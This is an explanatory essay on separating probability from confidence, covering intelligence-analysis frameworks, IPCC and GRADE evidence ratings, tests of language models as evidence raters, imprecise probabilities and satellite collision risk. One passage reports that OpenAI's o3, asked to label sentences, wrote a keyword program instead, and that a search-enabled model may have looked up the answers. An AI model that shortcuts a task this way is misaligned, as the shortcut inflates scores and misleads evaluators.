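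Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a doctor who can be nearly certain about a patient without knowing anything specific about her. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, the doctor can tell her before running any tests that she almost certainly does not have it. Even a positive result from a test that is right 99 per cent of the time for both sick and healthy people would raise her chance of having it to only about 1 per cent.

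The disease's frequency is weaker evidence about this patient than the make-up of a shuffled deck is about the top card. Shuffling makes the top card a random draw, but nobody picked the patient at random, and she may have come because of symptoms. If the doctor relies on the frequency before examining her, he is presuming that she is typical.

The events in the examples also differ in how likely they are before analysts see any specific evidence. Invasions are rare, so analysts need strong evidence to say that one will almost certainly happen tomorrow, and saying so with low confidence sounds absurd. But they could say that Sylvania almost certainly will *not* invade tomorrow while knowing very little about Sylvania.

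For a coherent believer, someone whose probabilities are consistent with one another, we can calculate how large each component can be when the stated probability is high. Her stated probability, m, must equal the average of her second-order curve. It must also equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, because if she expected new evidence to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now.

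The first condition limits the range. Each candidate probability q on her curve lies between 0 and 1, so q² is never larger than q, and the average of q² is at most m. The variance is the average of q² minus m², so it is at most m − m², or m(1−m). The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so for m = 0.97 it is at most √(0.97 × 0.03), or about 0.17. A coherent estimate of 97 per cent therefore cannot have a range as wide as the barely tested coin's, whose curve has a standard deviation of 0.22.

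The second condition limits responsiveness. Let x be the chance that she will later hold a probability of 50 per cent or less. Her later estimate is at most 0.5 in those cases and at most 1 in all others, so its average is at most 0.5x + (1−x), or 1 − x/2. This average has to equal m, so x is at most 2(1−m). If m is 97 per cent, x is at most 6 per cent. She would reach this limit if further evidence had a 6 per cent chance of lowering her estimate to exactly 50 per cent and otherwise made her certain.

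| Stated probability | Largest possible standard deviation | Largest possible chance of later falling to 50% or below |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.49 | 80% |
| 75% | 0.43 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.30 | 20% |
| 97% | 0.17 | 6% |
| 99% | 0.10 | 2% |

An analyst can coherently expect almost any amount of disagreement or change when her estimate is 60 per cent, but not when it is 97 per cent. If the 97 per cent is the plain average of ten colleagues' estimates, for instance, none of those estimates can be below 70 per cent.

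No such limit applies to the reliability of evidence. A Beta(97,3) distribution, with a mean of 97 per cent, is coherent whether it comes from 96 heads and 2 tails or from no tosses at all. One may object to such a confident prior from a forecaster who has seen no tosses, but the arithmetic does not determine which prior to use.

So "almost certain, low confidence" makes sense if the low rating refers to reliability. If it refers to range or responsiveness, the National Intelligence University researchers are close to right. An analyst contradicts herself if she says 97 per cent but also sees a 30 per cent chance that the next report will move her to 50 per cent, because her current estimate can then be at most 85 per cent.

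If the al-Kibar analysts really were nearly certain about the weapons programme, they could not have expected more intelligence to change their minds much. The reason to collect more was that it might supply evidence to justify an attack or show how urgent the threat was.

These limits apply only to the reversals a person expects, and an overconfident analyst will face more than she expects. They are also measured in percentage points, which can hide large proportional changes in a small risk. Someone who is 97 per cent sure that a dam will hold can coherently assign up to a 15 per cent chance to her confidence later falling to 80 per cent or below. If it did, her estimate of the risk of a breach would have risen from 3 per cent to at least 20 per cent.

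### Levin's proposal to rate the process

Levin (2025), in *Re-envisioning and Calibrating Certainty, Probability, and Confidence in Qualitative Analytic Judgments*, proposes a different division. He argues that when an analyst calls an attack "very unlikely", she is saying how certain she is that the adversary will not attack. He calls this *analytic certainty* and puts it on a scale from 50 to 99 per cent. *Communicated probability* is the term the client reads, such as "very unlikely". *Analytic confidence* would describe only the thoroughness of the work and no longer the evidence.

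Levin offers six tables for rating the work behind a conclusion, each scored from 0 to 4. They cover the breadth of the information, the methods, the size and diversity of the team, the depth of the reasoning, the time available, and the attention to alternatives. A lone analyst who relies on memory and intuition scores near zero, even if she reaches the same conclusion as a large team that took several days.

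To calculate certainty, the analyst draws an argument map, a diagram of the reasons for a judgment, the objections to it and the rebuttals to those objections. She rates the strength of each from 1 to 10, and then applies a formula:

certainty = 50% + ½ × (S − O)

S is the total strength of the reasons as a share of the maximum possible. O is the total strength of the objections, minus that of the rebuttals, as a share of the maximum for objections. In Levin's example, ten reasons total 64 out of 100, so S is 64 per cent. Seven objections total 54 out of 70 and the rebuttals total 42, which leaves 12 out of 70, so O is about 17 per cent. Certainty is 73.5 per cent.

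The map lets colleagues find the reason or rebuttal whose rating they dispute. The formula is harder to defend because S is effectively an average. If the analyst finds an eleventh reason that is sound but weak and rates it 3, S falls to 67 out of 110 and certainty drops to about 72 per cent, even though the new reason supports the judgment. A single decisive document also counts no more than any other reason rated 10. Levin acknowledges that the ratings are subjective and his sample maps contrived, and he does not test the formula against outcomes.

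The new meaning of confidence would have changed the al-Kibar briefing. Bush might have heard "high confidence" about the weapons programme, because two independent red teams and years of collection by several methods would have rated well for process. The missing separation plant would have counted against the programme only in the certainty figure, so a president who wanted to know what he could prove would have learned less from the confidence rating.

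Rigour may still be related to accuracy. In the same issue of the journal, Manger and van der Weide examined assessments from analyst training in the Dutch armed forces. More rigorous work tended to produce more successful predictions, but the link between rigour and the precision of the probabilities was weaker than expected.

### The three components in a language model

The reliability of a language model's answer depends on how much of it comes from material the model has read about the case, and how much from assumptions based on similar cases. Suppose a user asks whether a village library opens on Sundays. Without searching, a model might put the probability that it is closed at 90 per cent, because most small libraries close on Sundays. If the model then finds a current timetable showing that the library is closed on Sundays, the probability may barely rise, but the answer now rests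 on evidence about this library.

The model may have learned the opening hours from the timetable during training without retaining any record of the source, and a user cannot easily tell such a memory from a good guess. Researchers can test what the retrieved documents contributed by removing them and asking again, but they cannot remove the training in the same way. Friedman and Zeckhauser's measure needs an uninformed starting point, so it has no direct equivalent here.

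Range could correspond to disagreement among competent sources or to disagreement among repeated runs of the model, and the two can differ. If two national health bodies recommend different doses of a drug, a model that has learned only one of the recommendations may repeat it in every run, despite the disagreement among experts. If asked for an obscure date, the model may give different answers across runs even though every reference book gives the same day. Disagreement among sources is closer to what Friedman and Zeckhauser mean by range. When each run does its own search, disagreement among runs falls somewhere between the two, since the runs may find different documents.

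Responsiveness is how much the estimate would change with further research. One visit to the library's website would probably settle whether it opens on Sundays, while an estimate of who wrote an anonymous medieval chronicle may hardly change once the model has read the available scholarship. As with intelligence analysts, responsiveness depends on how much more research is assumed, so a model would have to say whether it means one more search or a day of research. A user can act on this component directly by asking the model to look again.

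The limits on a coherent believer also provide a simple check on a model's probabilities. If a model assigns 97 per cent to each of a hundred claims, further searching should lower at most six of them, on average, to 50 per cent or below. If twenty fall that far, the original probabilities were almost certainly too high.

Levin's process ratings would be easier to verify for a model than for a human team, since a log can show how many searches the model ran and which alternatives it considered. But many searches can return copies of the same press release, so the log would also have to show whether the results came from the same source.

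## Rating evidence by published criteria in climate science and medicine

Directive 203 requires American analysts to explain the basis for their confidence but gives them no criteria for rating it. Climate scientists and medical researchers have published such criteria, so an outsider can dispute a particular step in one of their ratings.

### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, adopted its current rules in 2010. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks each team of authors to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and to rate agreement as low, medium or high. The team then combines the two ratings into a confidence level, from very low to very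 high. Confidence should rise with evidence and agreement, but there is no formula for combining them, so two teams could both find "medium evidence, high agreement" and choose different levels.

These ratings roughly match two of Friedman and Zeckhauser's components, reliability of evidence and range of reasonable opinion. Authors must also explain in the chapter how they judged both, so readers can see what the confidence level is based on.

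The IPCC has a separate scale for probability, which it also calls likelihood. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "virtually certain" at least 99. "Unlikely" means at most 33 per cent, "very unlikely" at most 10 and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1, while "about as likely as not" covers 33 to 66 per cent. Unlike Directive 203's bands, these overlap heavily, so a finding with a probability of 95 per cent is both "likely" and "very likely". The guidance note also tells authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. The forecaster who gives two unknown mayoral candidates 50 per cent each would break that rule.

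Authors may use the likelihood scale only when they know enough:

| What the authors know | What they should report |
|---|---|
| The processes are poorly understood or hard to measure | Evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence, if possible |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | Likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
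| The probability of an event or outcome | Likelihood |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles |

In the last two cases confidence should be high or very high, and the authors need not state it. A reader who sees "very likely" on its own is supposed to assume the evidence is good.

The IPCC's rule differs from American intelligence practice, which lets an analyst attach any confidence level to any probability. An IPCC author in Michael Hayden's position over al-Kibar, nearly certain but short of evidence, would probably have had to report low confidence and leave out the near-certainty. The rule prevents false precision, but it leaves readers without a probability when the evidence is thin. An engineer choosing the height of a sea wall still needs a probability and will have to estimate it herself.

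The note is not entirely consistent about this. Another paragraph lets authors omit the confidence level if it is high or very high, which implies that they may give a likelihood with medium confidence as long as they state that confidence level. *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) reports criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. The IPCC had not updated the framework by then. It is now preparing its seventh assessment, and it is unclear whether authors will use the 2010 note or a revised one.

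### How GRADE works

Medicine's best-known system is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Systematic reviewers, who gather and analyse the studies on a question, use it to rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome separately. A drug might have high-certainty evidence that it lowers blood pressure but very low-certainty evidence that it prolongs life.

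The starting level depends on the type of study. Randomised trials start at high, as in the review *Effects of music interventions on disorders of consciousness*. Observational studies, in which researchers do not decide who gets a treatment or exposure, start at low, as in *Mitral Valve Prolapse and Anxiety Disorders*. Raters then look for five reasons to lower the level:

- *Risk of bias*: flaws in how researchers ran the studies.
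- *Inconsistency*: results that differ from study to study without a good explanation.
- *Indirectness*: patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question.
- *Imprecision*: too few participants or events, or a wide margin of error.
- *Publication bias*: signs that disappointing results never appeared in print.

A serious problem lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one lowers it by two. Observational evidence can also move up if the effect is large, if higher doses have larger effects, or if any remaining confounding (other differences between the groups) would probably have hidden the effect instead of creating it. The final rating is high, moderate, low or very low.

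Suppose a randomised trial tests a therapy meant to prevent relapses of depression. Six of the 60 patients who receive it relapse, against 15 of the 60 who do not. The risk falls from 25 to 10 per cent, a large reduction of 60 per cent. The rating starts at high. But the patients know whether they are getting the therapy and report their own relapses, so the raters lower the rating one level for risk of bias. Only 21 people relapse, and the 95 per cent interval for the reduction runs from 4 to 83 per cent, so they lower it another level for imprecision. The final rating is low certainty, though the best estimate of the reduction is still 60 per cent.

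That 60 per cent is the size of an effect, not the probability of a claim, so GRADE does not split uncertainty quite as intelligence agencies do. To get a claim that could have a probability, the raters have to choose a threshold. The claim might be that the therapy has some effect, or that its effect is big enough to matter to patients. *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) includes this choice among the decisions that a human must make before any software can rate the evidence. The interval in the example excludes zero but includes reductions too small to matter, so a rater who asks only whether the therapy works at all has less reason to mark the evidence down for imprecision.

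A larger effect can also receive a lower certainty rating. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, reproduce results from a review of cholera vaccines by Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation. Two doses of one vaccine reduced cases by 37 per cent at one year, with high certainty, and by 64 per cent at two years, with moderate certainty. The confidence interval at two years ran from 19 to 84 per cent, which may explain the lower rating. At five years the reduction was 80 per cent, with high certainty.

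### Who can check a rating

In all three fields, the people who write a judgment usually rate the evidence for it too, but outsiders can check more in some fields than in others. Intelligence sources are secret. Other scientists can read the literature that an IPCC chapter cites, but they cannot work out from the guidance note which confidence level a finding should have received. GRADE lets outsiders check the most, because a critic can see which problem lowered the rating at each step. In the depression example, anyone with the trial report can count the relapses and find out whether the patients knew which treatment they were getting.

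Raters must still judge whether a problem is "serious" or "very serious". A stricter rater might take two levels off the depression trial for imprecision and rate it very low. Even on risk of bias alone, human reviewers agree only about 80 per cent of the time in the better published comparisons and much less in others, according to *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*. The IPCC's guidance note suggests that each author write down a rating before the group discusses it, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. Recording separate ratings would also reveal disagreements like these.

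### Language models on the climate scale

In *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) reported the first test of language models against the IPCC's ratings. They collected 8,094 sentences from the sixth assessment that end with a confidence level, removed the level, and asked three models to supply it for 300 of the sentences. The models had four options, because "very low" hardly occurs in the reports. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, with 47 per cent correct after seeing four examples. Three people without expertise in climate science got 36 per cent correct. All three models rated low-confidence and medium-confidence statements too highly.

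The older GPT-3.5 distinguished the levels about twice as well in the one report published before its training data ended as in the two later ones. It may have memorized some of that report's text, but the difference could also arise because the three reports cover different subjects.

Two years later, newer models had barely improved. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports a score of 48.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.7 per cent with no reasoning, 45 per cent with a little, 35.7 per cent with somewhat more and 41.7 per cent with the maximum.

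Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 89.3 per cent. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that the models had lacked access to evidence, not the ability to reason about it. But the model may have looked up the answers. The IPCC's reports are online, with the confidence levels printed after the sentences, and the paper describes no step to keep the reports out of the search results.

Some of the answers can also be guessed from the wording. Instead of labelling 300 sentences one by one, OpenAI's o3 wrote a short program that looked for particular words, such as "suggest" for medium confidence. The program got 40.7 per cent right, more than the human volunteers. A far smaller model, trained on the other ClimateX sentences, got 53.7 per cent right, more than every large model without search. So ClimateX probably measures memory and familiarity with IPCC prose as much as any ability to weigh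 evidence. The models without search saw only one sentence for each finding, not the literature an IPCC author reads before rating it.

### Language models as raters of medical evidence

The same problem appeared in a much larger medical test. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters to rate the evidence behind 3,093 medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Sixteen gave usable answers without being shown examples. The median model was right 22 per cent of the time, slightly worse than random guessing, and its ratings barely correlated with the reference ratings.

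A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity was right 47 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if it had answered "low" every time, which would have scored 49 per cent because nearly half the claims had that rating. It ranked claims better than chance, but a classifier that used only the words of the claims ranked them better still. The internal signal also stopped working when Tayebi Arasteh tried it on claims rated under a different system. It seems to have reflected vocabulary more than the strength of the evidence.

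The reference ratings were not GRADE ratings either. Some came from two American task forces on preventive care and public health, but about 96 per cent came from an automated score for risk of bias in single trials. A specialist might struggle with this task too, because one sentence about a trial's result contains little information about how well the researchers ran it.

Models do better when they can read the study and the criterion is concrete. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found that GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on randomisation about as well as they agreed with one another. On overall risk of bias, it agreed with reviewers more than some pairs of reviewers agreed with each other, but less than the best-matched pair did. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* similarly found that models'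 judgments matched Cochrane's in 75 per cent of cases on randomisation, but in only 50 to 57.5 per cent on departures from the planned treatment. The models matched a second group of reviewers more often, so some of their apparent errors reflect disagreement between people.

Newer models show the same weakness on a different task. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) had ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro check observational studies against a checklist of what such studies should report. Both models agreed completely with human reviewers on standard formatting, but less on complex questions of method.

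Errors on separate criteria add up when a system combines the criteria into one rating. In a test on 115 Cochrane reviews, one automated GRADE system gave the same certainty level as human evaluators for 63 per cent of the evidence. It was 97 per cent accurate on the number of participants, 98 per cent on the quality of the review, 90 per cent on inconsistency and 73 per cent on risk of bias. If those errors were independent, the system would get all four right about 62 per cent of the time, close to its 63 per cent agreement on the final level.

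Polzak and colleagues tested 24 models on questions closer to what a doctor might ask a chatbot. They gave the models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked 284 questions about whether a treatment raised or lowered an outcome, made no difference, or had an effect that was uncertain or impossible to judge from the data. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62 per cent of questions. Accuracy rose with the GRADE certainty of the evidence. Models did worst when the reviewers had called the effect uncertain, because they tended to pick a definite answer instead. Telling the models to consider the study design and grade the evidence before answering did not fix this.

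Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism about weak studies. That is plausible, but weak evidence is also harder to interpret, so a second team of human reviewers might have disagreed with Cochrane more often where the evidence was weak. The models tested are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

*Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) found that studies of this kind rarely describe verifiable safeguards, so even good results call for some caution. A researcher who adjusts a model's instructions after seeing the test answers can make the model look better than it is.

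*AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, an official GRADE tool. Its first version applies a set of decision rules to each criterion under human oversight, and features based on generative AI will come later. Guyatt's group is building a separate AI tool for comparisons of two treatments, and will require it to justify every key decision so that a person can check each one.

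### Auditing a rating before the truth is known

The requirement to give reasons for a rating also matters for AI systems outside medicine. If a chatbot gives a claim only a probability of 80 per cent, a user can't check that figure until the truth is known. If the chatbot adds, "Low certainty, because the only trial had 21 relapses and the patients knew their treatment," the user can check both facts in the trial report. The rating needs correcting if either fact is wrong. If both are right and the user still disagrees, the dispute is about how much those problems should count.

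A company could audit a sample of such ratings every week, including ratings of claims that nobody will ever settle. It could also train a model to produce these ratings, but the model's output would have to include its threshold and its judgment on each criterion, because a rating of "low" alone is no easier to check than a percentage alone.

An audit can show that the model applied the criteria properly, but not that claims with low ratings turn out wrong more often than claims with high ones. GRADE's criteria can also miss problems such as fabrication. Evidence from a fabricated trial with an impeccable account of its methods could be rated high at the start and never downgraded.

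Well-supported claims sometimes fail. Tayebi Arasteh's collection includes 395 medical practices that were standard until a randomised trial overturned them, and nearly all have a "high" rating for the evidence that had seemed to support them. They are in the collection because they failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often high-certainty claims fail.

Researchers could test whether certainty ratings predict reliability by taking a large set of old ratings and measuring how much later, larger trials changed the estimates at each level. If low-certainty estimates changed no more than high-certainty ones, a model that agreed perfectly with human raters would have learned the rating convention but not which claims to distrust.

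## Representing thin evidence with ranges of probability

An analyst who writes "55 per cent, low confidence" states the probability and the quality of her evidence separately. Some philosophers and statisticians would rather express both with a range of probabilities. On this view, a person with thin evidence holds a wide range, such as 30 to 80 per cent, and usually narrows it as she learns more.

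The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1921 that new evidence can raise or lower a probability, but that either way "we have a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014). He called this the *weight* of an argument. Suppose a detective thinks a suspect is as likely to be guilty as not. A fingerprint raises her estimate to 80 per cent, and an alibi lowers it back to 50. The probability is the same as before, but its weight has grown because she now has two pieces of evidence.

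### Credal sets and betting prices

Keynes had no formula for weight. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley later developed theories that use a set of probability distributions, which Levi called a *credal set*, instead of a single one. In the encyclopedia's analogy, the set is a committee whose members each have a precise probability for every claim, and the whole committee represents one person's beliefs. The *lower probability* of a claim is the smallest that any member gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. Each member updates on new evidence in the ordinary way.

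Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, build such a committee from several fine-tuned versions of one language model. If five versions give an answer probabilities of 40, 55, 60, 70 and 75 per cent, its lower probability is 40 per cent and its upper probability is 75 per cent. The average is 60 per cent, but it would also be 60 if all five versions had given 60, so the average alone doesn't show whether the versions differed.

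Averaging can produce a belief that nobody on the committee holds. Suppose two advisers agree that two machines fail independently, but one gives each failure a probability of 1/3 and the other 2/3. The average probability for each machine is 1/2, so if the failures were independent, both would fail with probability 1/4. But the average probability of both failing is 5/18. Under the averaged probabilities, one failure therefore makes the other more likely, which neither adviser believes.

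Walley also interpreted the two numbers as betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow. Someone with a precise probability of 60 per cent will buy it below 60p and sell it above 60p. For someone with a range, the lower probability is the highest price at which she would buy, and the upper probability is the lowest at which she would sell. With a range of 40 to 75 per cent, she buys below 40p, sells above 75p and does neither in between. If her range is 0 to 100 per cent, she won't risk money on the ticket at any price.

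Selling the rain ticket for 75p puts her in the same position as buying a "no rain" ticket for 25p. So the upper probability of a claim and the lower probability of its negation always add up to 1.

A person with one precise probability is always willing to take at least one side of a bet. The encyclopedia's author finds that unsatisfactory as a picture of suspended judgement. The philosopher Jon Williamson disagrees, and argues that a single betting price makes sense as a standard for belief in a way that separate buying and selling prices do not. (How to choose when the members of a credal set recommend different actions is a separate dispute, in which Adam Elga has argued that probabilities should be sharp.)

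### Walley's model for repeated trials

For repeated trials such as coin tosses, Walley proposed a model that turns a count into a range. It starts from every Beta curve whose two parameters, a and b, are positive and add up to a fixed number, s. After k heads in n tosses, a member who started with a given value of a puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (a + k)/(n + s). If s is 2, a can take any value between 0 and 2, and the limits are:

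lower probability = k/(n + 2)

upper probability = (k + 2)/(n + 2)

The forecaster in effect adds two tosses with unknown results to those observed, counting both as tails for the lower probability of heads and both as heads for the upper.

| Heads observed | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 in 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 in 4 | 0.67 | 1 |
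| 50 in 100 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The width is 2/(n + 2), so it depends only on the number of tosses. In this model, at least, the width shows the weight of the evidence, and the position shows which way it points. The middle of the range, (k + 1)/(n + 2), is the probability that someone with a flat starting curve would give.

The range in the last row, 0.49 to 0.51, covers only the probabilities that members give to heads on the next toss. The coin's own chance of heads could lie outside that range. After about a hundred tosses split evenly between heads and tails, the middle 95 per cent of the curve for that chance still runs from 0.40 to 0.60.

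The value of s depends on how cautious one wants to be and cannot be determined from the tosses. With s = 1, two heads in four tosses would give a range of 0.40 to 0.60.

### Joyce's case for ranges

The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2005 that a single probability cannot distinguish the weight of evidence (how much there is) from its balance (which way it points). Someone who must give a single number would put the chance of heads at 50 per cent both for a coin known to be fair and for an untossed coin of unknown bias. Someone who can give a range would still say 50 per cent for the fair coin, but would say 0 to 100 per cent for the other.

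A defender of precise probabilities can reply that 50 per cent expresses suspended judgement about a coin toss. That works less well when the possibilities have no obvious symmetry. In Elga's example, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say what probability would be neutral about whether the next item is toothpaste.

Jake Chandler's version of the argument is more exact, and an example from cloud physics illustrates it. Suppose we know only that ice falls through a kilometre of cloud at between 1 and 2 metres per second. If we spread our probability evenly over the speeds, the chance that the ice falls faster than 1.5 metres per second is 50 per cent. But we could describe the same ignorance by the time the fall takes, which is between 500 and 1,000 seconds. A speed above 1.5 metres per second means a time below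 667 seconds, and an even spread over the times gives that a 33 per cent chance. The set of all distributions avoids the conflict because it favours neither description. Williamson answers that the choice of description already contains some of our evidence. That may be true for a physicist who has reasons to think in terms of speed, but it is hardly true for somebody without such reasons.

Miriam Schoenfield objects that evidence always supports a precise probability, and that people need ranges only because they can't work out what it is. The encyclopedia replies that this explains some ranges but does not show that every body of evidence supports a precise probability. Ranges also have a precision problem, because anyone who asks why a probability is 0.75 and not 0.74 can ask the same about both ends of a range, as the choice of s shows.

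### Starting from complete ignorance

A person who begins with the widest possible range may never be able to narrow it. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent of the time, and her credal set contains every probability from 0 to 100 per cent for the first hypothesis. She tosses the coin once and sees heads, which is nine times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. A probability of 50 per cent rises to 90, 10 per cent rises to 50, and 1 per cent rises to about 8. Every probability except 0 and 100 rises, but each value is replaced by one that started lower, so the range is still 0 to 100 per cent and will be after a thousand tosses.

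Walley accepted this. He thought complete ignorance was a trivial state that should be expected to lead to trivial conclusions, but that a nearly ignorant starting point could lead to reasonable ones. His own model gives the probability of heads on the next toss a range of 0 to 1 before any data, but the range narrows as data come in because no starting opinion in the set counts for more than two tosses. If that limit, s, were 1,000 tosses, then 50 heads in 100 tosses would leave a range of 0.05 to 0.95. With no limit on s, the range would never narrow.

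Susanna Rinard replies that nobody is ever completely ignorant in the required sense. Others would change the updating rule to remove members of the set that gave very low probabilities to what then happened. Both replies allow learning, but they weaken the claim that the range reflects only the evidence, because somebody has to decide before any evidence arrives how slowly a member may change in response to it.

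### White's coin

Learning something can also widen a range, which is called *dilation*. Roger White illustrated it in 2010 with a puzzle about a fair coin. He picks a claim, X, about which you know nothing, so your range for it is 0 to 100 per cent. White, who knows whether X is true, paints over both sides of the coin so that you can't tell which is heads. He then writes "X" on one side and "not X" on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. He tosses the coin and it lands with "X" facing up. How probable is it that the coin landed heads?

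Before you looked, every member of your committee gave heads a probability of 50 per cent. The "X" you see is on the heads side if X is true and on the tails side if X is false. The coin therefore landed heads only if X is true, so each member must now give heads the same probability as X. The members' probabilities for X cover the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent, so their probabilities for heads now do too.

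If "not X" had landed face up, a member who gave X 90 per cent would now give heads 10 per cent, and the range would again be 0 to 100. So you knew before looking that you would go from 50 per cent to complete ignorance, whatever you saw. White thinks this is irrational. A coherent believer's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, so if every possible observation leads to the same range, she should already hold that range.

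Defenders answer that each member does meet this condition. A member that gives X 90 per cent has an even chance of moving to 90 or 10 per cent for heads, which averages 50. The two possible resulting sets also differ, although their ranges for heads are identical, because members move to different probabilities in each. What you saw is relevant to heads for every member except one that gives X exactly 50 per cent. Ten people with different opinions about X would likewise start out agreeing about the coin and end up disagreeing, without any of them reasoning badly.

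This removes the charge of inconsistency, but dilation remains somewhat odd. For someone who holds precise probabilities, free information never makes a decision worse on average. Dilation undermines that result, although Bradley and Steele have partly restored it. The example also shows that a narrow range can rest on little evidence. The 50 per cent came from the symmetry of the coin, and the range widened after you learned something.

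### One curve and its resilience

Those who prefer precise probabilities can instead represent weight by keeping one curve over the possible chances and looking at how it would respond to new evidence. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called a probability *resilient* if new evidence would move it little. Both coins have a 50 per cent probability of heads, but only the well-tested coin's is resilient, and this difference is visible in their curves.

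In an example from a comment on the blog post *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning*, Alice and Bob both put the chance of rain at 80 per cent, but Alice has read a good forecast and Bob is guessing. Suppose Bob would go to 95 per cent if the forecast said rain and to 20 per cent if it said sun. His 80 per cent is the average of those two figures, weighted by an 80 per cent chance that the forecast says rain. He should check the forecast before he leaves the house, and he should not bet against Alice until he has.

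Unlike a range, a curve also shows which candidate probabilities are more plausible. If a coin lands heads in two of four tosses, someone told only "0.33 to 0.67" has no reason to consider 0.5 more plausible than 0.35.

The curve does worse when there is no evidence. A flat curve for an untossed coin implies that the probability of two heads in a row is exactly 1/3, which is surprisingly definite for a coin nobody knows anything about. Walley's model gives a range of 0 to 1. Someone using a curve also has a single betting price for the next toss, however little she knows. She can use resilience to judge how much she might learn, but it gives her no reason to prefer a bet on the fair coin to one on the unknown coin at the same price.

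Walley's model combines the two approaches, since each member of its credal set is a curve. Someone who keeps the whole set can work out how another toss would change each curve. A report of only the two ends of the range omits that information.

### One range, several causes

A range does not show why it is wide. All of these could produce "33 to 67 per cent":

| Source of the range | What might narrow it |
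|---|---|
| A coin has landed heads twice in four tosses | More tosses |
| Two laboratories have each tossed the coin 10,000 times, and one reports 33 per cent heads, the other 67 | Finding out which laboratory made a mistake |
| Someone asks whether it will rain in London tomorrow, which has a 33 per cent chance if she means a wet morning in the centre and 67 if she means any rain anywhere | Asking what she means |
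| Two pumps each have a two in three chance of working, and nobody knows whether they tend to fail together, so the chance that both work has this range | Records of joint failures |

Walley tentatively suggested measuring the weight of evidence by the width of a range of probabilities. This does not work in general, as the example of the laboratories shows, because they have far more evidence than anyone who has seen four tosses. Levi pointed out that imprecision can also arise because a person may have a definite opinion but be unable to say exactly what it is.

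The committee of language models has similar problems. Manchingal and colleagues note that versions of a model often begin an answer differently, for instance with "Special" or "special", while agreeing on its meaning. Unless somebody groups the answers by meaning, the range reflects differences in spelling. Adding another version can also widen the range but never narrow it, so the width depends partly on how many versions were trained. A user who sees "33 to 67 per cent" still needs a sentence explaining where the range came from, just as a reader of "low confidence" does.

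### Satellites and false confidence

Precise probabilities can also mislead when the data are poor, as satellite operators have found. When two satellites are about to pass close to each other, analysts use tracking data to estimate the distance between them. They represent the error in that estimate as a bell-shaped distribution of possible positions. The probability of collision is the share of the distribution that falls inside a circle whose radius, R, is the combined size of the two satellites.

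Suppose the best estimate is a miss by five times R. If the tracking is very precise, almost none of the cloud reaches the circle, and the probability is close to zero. As the tracking error grows, more of the cloud reaches the circle, and the probability rises to about 1.5 per cent. If the error keeps growing, the cloud spreads so widely that less of it falls inside the circle, and the probability drops to about 0.12 per cent when the error is 20 times R. Engineers call this drop *probability dilution*. If the probability is taken at face value, an operator could make a satellite look safer by tracking it badly.

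Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, show how bad this can get. Even if the data point to a direct hit, the computed probability can be no higher than 1 − exp(−R²/2S²), where S is the standard deviation of the error in each direction. They compared this with a threshold of 0.044 per cent, above which a NASA team treated an encounter as high risk:

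| Error as a multiple of combined size (S/R) | Highest probability an analyst can compute | Chance that a real head-on collision exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50% | 91% |
| 20 | 0.12% | 65% |
| 35 | 0.04% | 0% |

At a ratio of 10, the analyst will always be at least 99.5 per cent sure that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. Ratios above 10 are usual, according to Balch and colleagues. Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point, because by the same formula the calculated probability of a collision can never exceed 1 in 10,000 once the ratio passes about 71.

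They trace the problem to the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. If poor data give an analyst little reason to believe in a collision, the rule forces her to assign nearly all of her probability to "no collision", although the data barely support that either. Lower probabilities, the bottom ends of the ranges, don't have to add up to 1, so both claims can have little support at once.

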